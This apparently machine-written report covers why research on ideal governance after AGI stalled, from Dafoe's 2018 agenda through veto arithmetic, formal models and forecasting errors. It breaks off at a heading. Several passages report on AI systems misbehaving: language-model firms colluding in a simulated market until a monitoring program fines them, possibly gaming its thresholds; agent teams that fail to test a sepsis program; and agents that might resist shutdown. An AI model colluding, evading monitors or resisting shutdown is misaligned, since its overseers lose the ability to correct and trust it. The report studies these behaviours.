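# Why research on ideal governance after AGI made little progress

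## The research programme on ideal governance

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the field that studies them. One branch of the field, ideal governance, studies the institutions people would want in a world with advanced AI if they could cooperate well enough to build them, whether or not those institutions are likely or currently available. In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe made ideal governance one of the field's three parts and drew up the first long list of questions about it. Few researchers took up those questions, although AI governance as a whole grew quickly.

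### The terms

On the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* podcast in 2018, Dafoe called regulation a very small subset of governance, which also includes public opinion, industry norms and policies that nobody intended. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, which shares the agenda's title, Dafoe (2022) distinguished a descriptive sense of the term (whatever rules and institutions in fact shape AI) from a normative one (the hope that these lead to good decisions). Ideal governance belongs with the normative sense. The neighbouring field of AI safety deals with the technical question of how to build systems that behave as intended.

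In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, but definitions vary. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and use a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans as their reference point. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. Dafoe used the term more loosely in the 2018 agenda, for AI that can reason broadly across domains, and noted that such a system might in principle still reason worse than an adult human.

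"Post-AGI" means the period after AGI exists and has begun to change the economy and politics, so whether that period has begun depends on how AGI is defined. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he thought so too. AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither offered a definition or a test. When Google DeepMind launched an institute that same month to study what comes next, it described AGI only as close, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

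Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term "transformative AI" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify by speeding up science enormously, even if it lacked many abilities that any human has. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because it sounds similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Dafoe lowered the threshold to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, partly so that researchers would keep watching developments that look small. He remarked that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that it is then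 difficult to say what counts as "radical". Below, "transformative AI" has the stricter meaning, measured against the Industrial Revolution.

### The 2018 agenda

By 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, housed the Center for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe directed. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), an interview from that spring, Dafoe said the group had almost a dozen people. Version 1.0 of the agenda, published that August, runs to 53 pages and consists largely of questions.

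The case for urgency rested on a survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave roughly a 10% chance that machines would beat all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two. Dafoe did not think such forecasts especially reliable, but he thought the dangers grave enough to prepare for: totalitarian rule that nobody can dislodge, war between great powers, AI systems that do not share human values, and competition that slowly erodes what people care about. He wrote that building the right institutions was plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition for dealing with these risks. Yet the design of institutions comes at the end of the document, just before an appendix on forecasting.

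Dafoe explained the three parts by comparing the task to building a new city. The first part is understanding materials, such as trends in the price and strength of steel. In AI this is the *technical landscape*, which covers which capabilities may appear, in what order and how fast, and what it would take to make them safe. The second is understanding the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and can easily harm one another. This corresponds to *AI politics*, which covers unemployment and surveillance at home and races between firms or states abroad. The third, *ideal governance*, corresponds to working out how infrastructure, laws and norms could make the best city, and drawing a master plan on which the rival parties might converge. The comparison makes ideal governance look a little easier than it is, since city planners have other cities to study.

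The labels took some time to settle. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, the third part was still called simply "AI governance". Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, added a fourth part, "Policy", for turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions.

### What the ideal governance part contained

Dafoe framed the central question as "What would we cooperate to build if we could?" He posed it in ideal terms because people can steer towards a goal they have stated, and rivals can agree on one they find attractive. He wanted proposals to be politically stable rather than utopian, so they had to suit the interests of powerful parties and specify who could make which decisions, under what conditions and by what voting rules.

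The questions fall under three headings. One, *values and principles*, covers what publics, elites, AI researchers, governments and companies want from AI, and how to mediate conflicts between them. Values change, so Dafoe also looked for principles that could "learn with us" and keep people from large mistakes in the meantime. He pointed to a list of policy desiderata he had written with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn, and singled out the tension between security, which includes the power to halt dangerous technology, and autonomy, which includes freedom and national sovereignty.

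*Institutions and mechanisms* concerns the arrangements that would serve those values. Security might require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with a ready means of shutting them down. It is an open question whether several cooperating powers could manage this or authority would have to be concentrated, and which arrangement would infringe least on everybody else. The same institution would also have to withstand both capture by a would-be dictator and the tyranny of a majority, which countries have long guarded against with elections, independent courts, divided powers and federalism. Security is hard to combine with these protections because an authority strong enough to shut down any AI project on earth would be an attractive target for capture. Dafoe urged AI researchers to learn from scholars of constitutions and collective choice, and to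 recruit them, rather than reinvent political science. He noted that hardly anyone was applying those disciplines to AI.

The last heading, *positive visions*, has a single paragraph. Dafoe conceded that the institutional work was unlikely to produce a simple solution soon. In the meantime, he wanted a simple, appealing picture of what everyone stands to gain, so that the parties would stop squabbling over relative shares. The paragraph's only footnote is "Paretotopia?", presumably a reference to the Pareto improvement, a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

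Dafoe gave two reasons for asking these questions so early. One is that present and future governance problems overlap extensively. They differ mainly in whose interests need representing, whether the institution must compete economically or militarily, and the stakes. Like existing alliances, an international coalition to build AI would need a constitutional commitment to some common good, a way to assure its members' publics and leaders that it is well run, and a credible way to show outsiders that it poses no threat.

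The other reason is that people can embed principles more easily while the stakes are low. Dafoe's example is a commitment to share future wealth. Suppose that two firms each have an even chance of winning a prize of 100, and that each values money at the square root of the amount. Without a deal, each firm's expected value is half of √100, or 5. If they agree beforehand to split the prize, each is sure of √50, or about 7.1, so both should sign. Once one firm has won, it would get 10 by keeping the whole prize and only 7.1 by splitting it, so it would no longer agree.

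This is a good argument for acting early on commitments whose content is already clear. It is weaker for institutions in general, because an early arrangement is worth having only if it still suits conditions when people come to rely on it. Dafoe acknowledged that advanced AI could change conditions so much that earlier insights would no longer be relevant.

Ideal governance takes up four of the document's 53 pages, compared with 19 for the technical landscape and 14 for AI politics. Dafoe called it the least developed cluster, both in the document and among people working on AI governance. Five years later, a prominent literature review, Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), had no part called ideal governance. It sorts the field into work that clarifies problems, identifies options or prescribes policies. It covers some of the subject under other names, including lessons from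 political theory, rules of thumb for designing international institutions and proposals for new ones.

### A veto over a shared AGI project

A question is tractable if a researcher can expect to make progress on it with known methods and a reasonable amount of work. Dafoe gave three signs of tractability: the researcher can describe a promising and well-defined research strategy, the question can be tackled in isolation from others, or it reduces to resolvable questions of fact. These are hints, and a tractable question need not show all of them.

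Some questions in the agenda do show all of them. One is how fast the computing power behind leading AI systems is growing. A researcher can list the notable systems, estimate the computation used to train each, and fit a line, without needing a theory of international politics. Dafoe cites Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who did this and found a doubling every three and a half months over five years.

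A question from the other end of the document is who should hold a veto over decisions if several states pool their money, chips and staff in a single AGI project.

Researchers can study ideal governance through arithmetic and history, but there is no obvious path from their results to a recommendation. If each of five members would approve a given step with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest, and each holds a veto, the step is approved about 59% of the time. With ten members, the figure drops to 35%. That may be welcome when the step is the launch of a powerful new system, but it is alarming when the step is an emergency shutdown, so a sensible charter would probably treat the two kinds of decision differently. For historical cases, Dafoe suggested to Wiblin and Harris that researchers study the physics laboratory CERN, the International Space Station and the attempts to put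 nuclear technology under international control. Vetoes were partly at issue in one of those attempts, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international atomic authority that would have denied the great powers a veto over the punishment of violators. The plan failed, but Dafoe largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for that and did not regard the episode as a clean natural experiment.

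Isolating the question is harder, because how much a formal veto matters to a member depends on what that member could do if it left. A state able to build AGI alone within a few months has something close to a veto even if the charter doesn't grant one, while a state without chips or engineers has only the powers the charter gives it. To say who should hold formal power, a researcher therefore needs to know how many states could build AGI alone, whether inspectors could detect a secret project, and how quickly the members would have to decide in a crisis. Those questions belong to the technical landscape and to AI politics, and most were open in 2018.

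Facts alone can't settle the question either. Someone who puts national autonomy first will give many members a veto, while someone whose greatest fear is that one member will block a shutdown will not. They could agree on every prediction and still disagree about the charter. Part of the question is factual, such as how often a given rule would produce deadlock, but that part concerns an organisation that does not exist.

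The veto question therefore shows only one of the three signs, and only partly. Dafoe was more hopeful about the area as a whole. He told Wiblin and Harris that institutional design and public choice (the economic study of political decisions) already had projects defined well enough for people to start on. In the same conversation he said that it was hard to do experiments about the future, and that nobody yet knew which core problems were "precise enough and modular enough" to focus on. These views can both be right, because researchers can study the properties of voting rules but have trouble turning the results into advice about an AGI project. The next four sections cover where research on such questions fails: testing a design, knowing what world it is for, ranking it against its rivals, and finding anyone in a position to use it.

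## Why designs for post-AGI institutions are hard to test

### How people learn which institutions work

Researchers mostly learn about institutions by comparing countries, finding natural experiments, running laboratory games, or watching people try an arrangement and then revise it. The literature on governance design that Karnofsky called for in 2022 would have had to rely on these methods. All of them require people to live under an institution, at least briefly, before anyone can learn much about it.

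Comparing countries requires the most history. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton listed 935 constitutions that more than 200 states had adopted since 1789. They coded the features of the texts they could obtain, and recorded when each constitution ended and shocks such as wars and coups. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the risk that a constitution would end in a given year. The expected lifespan was 19 years, and only about one in five constitutions reached the age of 50. Constitutions lasted longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed and written with wider public participation. The study needed two centuries of data and several hundred constitutions that had ended, and it still leaves some doubt about causes, because countries that write flexible constitutions may be stable for other reasons.

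A natural experiment removes much of that doubt. India amended its constitution in 1993 to reserve a third of village council headships for women, and the states chose the councils more or less at random. For *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo surveyed 265 councils about two years after the elections and counted the wells, roads and other works each had paid for. Councils with a reserved headship spent more on what women in the area had asked for, above all drinking water. Because of the near-random selection, the reservation very probably caused the difference.

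Laboratory games are faster still, with a session lasting an hour or two. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Each token put into a common pot returned 0.4 to every member, so the group received 1.6 and the contributor lost 0.6. Without fines, contributions fell over ten rounds. When players could pay to fine one another, contributions in groups that stayed together rose close to the full 20.

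Most real institutions have improved through trial and revision. The Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, required all thirteen American states to agree to any amendment. Each state therefore had the kind of veto that a member of a shared AGI project might want. When Congress asked for the power to levy a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts, Rhode Island blocked the proposal, and New York later blocked another version. The constitution that replaced the Articles in 1789 requires only three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. That change took eight years, and the states could make it because the union had survived the failure of the Articles and nobody had the power to stop them from replacing the Articles.

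### Missing data and data that does not transfer

No society has a track record of governing itself after AGI. Even if the September 2026 announcements that AGI had arrived are correct, researchers have only about three months of post-AGI history to study.

Some of the missing cases would accumulate over time, but slowly. Suppose countries and companies eventually adopt ten post-AGI charters, and charters fail at a steady rate that leaves half in force after 19 years. On average, about three of the ten would fail in the first decade, compared with 1.7 under a rival design that halved the yearly risk. Luck alone easily produces a gap of one or two failures, so nobody could tell from these figures which design was better. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton could study hundreds of constitutions, but a handful of AGI projects won't produce that many charters.

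Another problem is that the plentiful data on elections, courts, taxes and alliances may not transfer to a society with AGI. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter, shows on a small scale how findings can fail to transfer. They ran a version of the punishment game in 16 cities. In some cities fines supported cooperation, as in the earlier experiment. In others, including Athens and Muscat, many players fined people who had contributed generously, and fining did little for cooperation. The effect of the same rules depended on something about the players that the original experiment had held constant without anyone noticing. Running the game in more cities revealed this, but nobody can yet run it in a society with AGI.

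Researchers can fix a lack of data by observing more cases. But if data from before AGI does not apply afterward, another thousand cases from that period may not help. Researchers then have to know why an institution worked and whether that reason will still hold.

The value of human labour is probably the most important condition that could change after AGI. In his December 2025 workshop lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes land as the bottleneck in production for most of history, when people were disposable. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce factor, but if machines can reproduce labour, it will no longer be the bottleneck. Governments that give their citizens votes, schools and legal rights have also needed those citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This has been true in nearly every rich democracy, so we can't tell from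 historical data how much of the citizens' good treatment came from the vote and how much from the government's need for them. Oil states depend less on taxing work, and many have worse institutions than their wealth would suggest. They are only a partial exception, though, because they still need people to staff their armies and police.

A ruler who wants to ignore an election has so far needed many people to go along, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. Automated weapons and surveillance could remove this check even if the constitution stayed the same. Governments that obeyed a court's rulings for a century might have done so partly because of the same check.

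It is also unclear who would count as a citizen. Results about voting rules generally take the electorate as given. If AI systems could vote, and somebody could copy one a thousand times on the eve of an election, "one member, one vote" would give power to whoever owned the most computers. Excluding AI systems might leave a growing share of those affected by the law, and perhaps harmed by it, without a say. The *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* in May 2026 asked participants which assumptions about civilisation AGI would break. The question is still open, and researchers who don't know which conditions will change can't tell which existing findings they can still rely on.

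Trial and revision is also risky because a failed trial might be permanent. *AGI and Lock-in*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AGI would make ultra-stable institutions possible. Written law decays because later generations reinterpret or forget it. AGI could preserve entire minds, so people could consult an institution's founders about choices that arise long after the founders die. National constitutions have a life expectancy of 19 years, so countries have usually had another chance within a generation. They would lose that chance if a badly designed institution never decayed.

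Some trials are still possible. A town could test a new way of sharing income from automation, and a company could test a new kind of board, with little risk to anyone else. Such trials are informative about institutions that work the same way at any scale, but much less so about a body that could shut down any AI project on earth, because a small trial would leave out the power that makes that design dangerous.

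### What formal models can add

A formal model derives its results from assumptions, so it doesn't need past cases. Two researchers made arguments of this kind on 14 July 2025, at a workshop on post-AGI "civilizational equilibria" held alongside the machine-learning conference ICML. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Dafoe on how technological competition can erode citizens' welfare, and Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied.

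*Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) outlines MacInnes's argument. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the society competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. When competition is severe enough, a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

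The full version, *Anarchy as Architect*, appeared in International Studies Quarterly (2024). Its model gives each technically possible form of society a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness. States cannot keep a form that falls too far behind their rivals. A new technology can therefore lower welfare even when it makes a better society possible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best available society has a welfare of 8 and a competitiveness of 6, and a state survives if it is within one point of the most competitive form in use. A new technology raises that society to a welfare of 9 and a competitiveness of 7. It also makes possible a harsh society with a welfare of 3 and a competitiveness of 9, and a slightly milder one with 4 and 8. Once any state adopts the harshest form, the best society is two points behind and cannot last. The highest welfare a state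 can then sustain is 4, half the level before the new technology.

MacInnes and colleagues offer historical cases. Bronze was effective but scarce, so it favoured small elites who fought from chariots and dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power spread out again. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they do not show how competitive the world will be after AGI or whether the most competitive societies will be the harsh ones. The conclusion depends on both.

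Patell used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the successful ones become more common. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) briefly reports Patell's result that if there are only two states, an equilibrium maintains welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* gives the two-state case as one example of when citizens' welfare can survive.

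A simpler textbook game, not Patell's, illustrates why the number of states might matter. Suppose a state gains 3 for one year by dropping its citizens' protections. Its rival then does the same, and every year after that both are worse off by 1 than if neither had done so. Either state will hold back if its later losses, discounted for delay, add up to more than 3. Mutual restraint is more fragile among many states, because one defector can set off the rest. If each state independently has a 95% chance of holding back, two states both do so about 90% of the time, but twenty all do so only 36% of the time. Restraint fails even between two states if a one-year lead is enough to win outright, since the loser has no later years in which to respond. Whether an early lead in AGI would be that decisive is one of the most disputed questions.

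In Levine and Modica's *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, conflict also selects among societies, favouring more powerful states. When outsiders have little influence, the model tends towards a single hegemon, which in a simple example has inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. In Patell's model, by contrast, two states may protect their citizens. The models make different assumptions about what states can do to each other, and a few observations from the post-AGI world would help a great deal in choosing between them.

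Researchers can check some of the assumptions against history. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that states took up new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among them. This supports MacInnes's premise that rivalry pushes states to adopt new technologies, and it is consistent with the idea that states would face less pressure if there were fewer of them. The paper does not examine whether adopting a technology leads states to treat their citizens badly.

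Schaeffer wondered in his notes whether MacInnes's talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". Hardly anyone would deny that institutions affect both welfare and competitiveness. The controversial part is the phrase "sufficiently competitive", and the argument gives no threshold for how much competition is sufficient and no way to measure it in advance. Duvenaud, one of the organisers, later told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that he wished they had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. In his view, no one had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive AGI. The exchange did make some progress by narrowing a general worry to the question of how many states compete and what a lead is worth, though a researcher would still have to estimate both before recommending a design.

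### What experiments with AI agents can add

Researchers can also build a small artificial society and change its rules. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, is an early example that still used people. Groups of four players with unequal amounts of money paid into a fund that grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among them. The researchers trained an AI system on simulated players, built to imitate real ones, and rewarded it for designing a rule that would win votes. New human players then tried the AI's rule and a rival one, and voted. Majorities preferred the AI's rule to equal shares, and to returning money in proportion to what each player had paid in. The AI's rule based each player's payout on the share of their own money they contributed, and gave almost nothing back to those who contributed less than about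 half. The vote by real people was an independent check on the simulation. But the game took less than an afternoon, and although players could hold back their own money, they could not stop the rule from dividing whatever was in the fund.

By 2026 researchers were using language models to play the members of experimental societies. Language models are in one respect better subjects than students: AI agents would presumably be among the members of a post-AGI society, so experiments on them would give direct evidence about part of its population.

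*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested rules against collusion in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two AI-run firms sold two goods over many rounds. In an earlier experiment that the paper set out to replicate, each good sold for 100 minus half the total quantity produced, and firms paid 40 or 50 to make each unit. Firms in such a market can collude without communicating if each makes mostly one good and leaves the other to its rival, which gives each a near-monopoly.

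The study compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions also included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public record of quantities and market shares and penalised suspicious patterns. Penalties started with warnings, rose to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and ended with suspension from the market. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

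The written ban barely reduced collusion. On a scale of collusion from 0 to 4, the average was 3.10 with no rules, 3.02 with the ban and 1.82 with enforcement. Severe collusion occurred in 50%, 44% and 6% of runs, respectively. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse under the ban than without it. Enforcement lowered the average in all six combinations of models, but it required frequent intervention, with 303 warnings and 427 fines over the 90 runs.

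The reasoning behind the enforced regime is ordinary deterrence. If collusion earns a firm an extra Δπ per round, the chance p of triggering a penalty multiplied by the expected loss S from that penalty must be at least as large:

pS ≥ Δπ

If collusion is worth 100 and the program catches a quarter of it, the penalty must be at least 400 to deter it. This principle doesn't depend on the firms being AI, so it is a good candidate for transfer.

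It is less clear that these particular rules would work as well outside the simulation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues screened several candidate sets of rules, discarded those that left severe collusion in place, and tried the best on another family of models before fixing the rules and collecting the reported runs. This is a sensible way to design rules for a simulation that can be run quickly and reset. The enforcement program also monitored concentration and specialisation, which the researchers used to measure collusion. They acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. Most importantly, the enforcer stood outside the market, so no firm could bribe it, leave its jurisdiction or vote to abolish it. A designer of post-AGI institutions has to find an enforcer that powerful states and companies will tolerate.

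The findings can also change with the task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this when it compared single agents with teams of nine built from the same Claude model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for at least 95% of cases to be caught at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both targets, so they had to decide whether to prioritize saving lives or limiting costs.

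With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Testing only the news task would have suggested that this model could safely work in teams.

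Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was failing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This explanation fit the news task less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help on either task. The most effective change was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone and to give one agent both responsibility for overall safety and the authority to change any part of the program.

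Human organisations have long had the same trouble, and a charter for a shared AGI project would probably be better if it named someone responsible for the whole project. But the result concerns teams whose members all wanted the project to succeed, while the members of a political institution usually want different things.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to that situation by giving each agent a different user to serve. Over 77 scenarios in four settings, it compared a single coordinator acting for every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message each other.

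| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Programmers sharing a queue before a release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | A lead, a stated order of priority and a rule to drop the last request |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments | 84% success | 71% | Firm instructions on booking (95%) |
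| Groups placing a shared order or booking | Honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the team | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

The coordinator won in all four settings, but the effects of the remedies differed. A lead made a large difference to the computing budget. For shared orders, letting only a lead check out fixed 47% of failed attempts, about the same as running them again (46%), while forcing agents to read their messages before checkout fixed 73%. The effect of communication also varied. On the computing budget, agents that could not talk achieved only 7% of the best possible value, but at the clinic, where all agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5 agents did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%). If the value of a leader or free communication changes between a food order and a clinic, it would be rash to assume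 either result holds for an international alliance.

The work also takes a fair amount of time and computation. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running all the arrangements in their 74-scenario benchmark once, one after another, takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That is much quicker than waiting for constitutions to fail, but new models arrive every few months, and the sepsis results suggest that a rule may need retesting on each one.

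The coordinator's success is little evidence for central authority, whose merits are an open question in Dafoe's agenda. The coordinator had nothing to gain by favouring one user, and no user tried to seize control of it, whereas Dafoe was concerned about an authority powerful enough to be worth capturing. To test for that, researchers would have to give the coordinator a reason to cheat, give some users the means to take it over, and see whether the others could still remove it. They could run such an experiment on AI agents now. It would help them find weak points in a charter before anyone signed it, but they could not learn from it whether human citizens would notice the cheating in time or have any power left to stop it.

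## How uncertainty about the future undermines advance designs

A charter could pass every test researchers can devise and still be wrong for the world after AGI. For example, a rule might let an international body shut down a dangerous AI project. As with the veto over a shared AGI project, the rule's value depends on how many actors control AGI and how fast it improves, and nobody knew either in 2018. It also depends on whether AI systems act as agents, pursuing goals over long periods, or as services that do one job on request, because an agent might itself resist a shutdown, whereas with a service only the owner has to obey. Somebody also has to enforce the order, so a designer needs to know who will hold military power. That could be a government, an alliance or, if AI transforms weapons, the developer that refuses to comply.

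### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In an essay of September 2020, Dafoe described three perspectives on advanced AI, each of which answers these questions differently.

In the *superintelligence perspective*, one AI agent, or a handful, becomes vastly more capable than people, possibly very quickly by improving itself. Developers who think they are in a winner-take-all race will be tempted to neglect safety, so somebody has to manage the competition. The winner then has to decide how to arrange control over the system and share the wealth it produces. Dafoe called this problem "constitution design" because the solution would amount to a constitution over the superintelligence.

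The *ecology perspective* replaces the single agent with a worldwide mixture of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Dafoe gave two examples. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, machine minds displace people from the economy and multiply until they live at subsistence level. Eric Drexler expects a large number of superhuman but narrow services, which would be easier to build safely than one general agent. Neither case has a single system to write a constitution for. To keep competition from eroding what people value, an institution would have to limit it across a whole population, much of which might not be human.

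The *general-purpose-technology perspective*, which Dafoe thought closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts, compares AI to steam power or electricity. Even fairly ordinary systems could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheaper, concentrate markets and weaken nuclear deterrence, often without anyone being to blame. The combustion engine, for example, contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to identify one person or group who could have prevented them by behaving better. Most of the institutional work would then be revising taxes, competition law and arms control through bodies that largely exist already.

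A designer who expects the wrong one of these worlds will end up with the wrong kind of institution. A constitution for one superintelligence is of little use if power is spread over thousands of companies, and better competition law won't restrain a system that has become more powerful than every government. Dafoe saw merit in all three perspectives and recommended a broad portfolio of research. That is sensible advice for a funder, who can pay for work on each of them, but it is less helpful to the parties to a charter, who eventually have to sign one text. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) still described the debates about how to prepare as polarised.

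### An illustrative choice between three institutions

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of institution can depend on these expectations. Suppose that one, a few or many developers control AGI, that going from human-level AI to something far beyond it takes weeks, years or decades, and that AI systems are agents, services or a mixture. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible worlds, and adding three possibilities for who holds military power would raise the number to 81. Some combinations are unlikely. For instance, if the step beyond human-level AI takes only weeks, many developers will hardly have time to catch up with the leader.

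The table shows scores out of 10 for three institutions in three of the 27 worlds. These three worlds correspond roughly to Dafoe's perspectives. The expected scores assume that they have probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, from left to right, and that the other 24 can be ignored.

| Institution | One developer, weeks, agents | Many developers, years, mixture | A few developers, decades, services | Expected score | Largest regret |
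|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World authority that can halt any project | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Treaty with mutual inspection | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.0 | 4 |
| Separate national regulators | 0 | 6 | 10 | 7.8 | 8 |

National regulators have the highest expected score: 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.8. They do very well in the most likely world but are useless in the least likely one.

Another rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given world is the gap between its score and the best score available there. The best scores in the three worlds are 8, 8 and 10, so the treaty has regrets of 4, 0 and 3. Its largest regret is 4, compared with 6 for the world authority and 8 for the national regulators, so the rule picks the treaty.

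Both rules are reasonable. Expected value suits people who trust their probabilities, while minimax regret suits people who don't and are afraid of a mistake they can't undo. Small changes in the probabilities can also change which institution has the highest expected value, so three people who agree on every score in the table could still recommend three different institutions. If the first world has a probability of 25% and the third 45%, the treaty overtakes the national regulators, by 6.55 to 6.3. If the first world has a probability of 60% and the others 20% each, the world authority ranks first with 6.6.

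Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but its result depends on which worlds are on the list. Suppose someone adds a version of the second world in which developers can hide their projects from the treaty's inspectors, but not from an authority with the right to search anywhere. If the treaty scores 1 there, the national regulators 3 and the authority 8, the treaty's largest regret rises to 7 and the rule now selects the authority, even though nothing about the original three worlds has changed.

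### Whether forecasts can supply the probabilities

Better forecasts would reduce the problem, but the recent record is discouraging. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

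Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July.

The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the listed problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

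Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described a rapid route to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, a preliminary update put the figure at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on the scenario together but disagree about the speed of improvement, one of the facts on which a design depends. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is about one year, and Lifland's is about two.

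Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) is more suspicious of such predictions. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that uncertainty helps AGI's promoters, because promises about a vague and distant future keep attracting money and are nearly impossible to verify. That fits some claims about the transformation of civilisation, but not the predictions graded by Todd and by Lifland and Kokotajlo, which had dates and numbers and turned out wrong in ways that anyone can check.

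These errors do not rule out advance design. They are mostly about when AI will reach a given level, and a charter for a few rival developers may suit them as well in 2048 as in 2028. Early arrival mainly leaves less time to build the institution. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. But benchmark scores are among the easier things to forecast, because they have a definition, a date and usually a trend. It is harder to forecast who will control AGI, or whose orders its weapons will follow, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

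### What methods for deep uncertainty require

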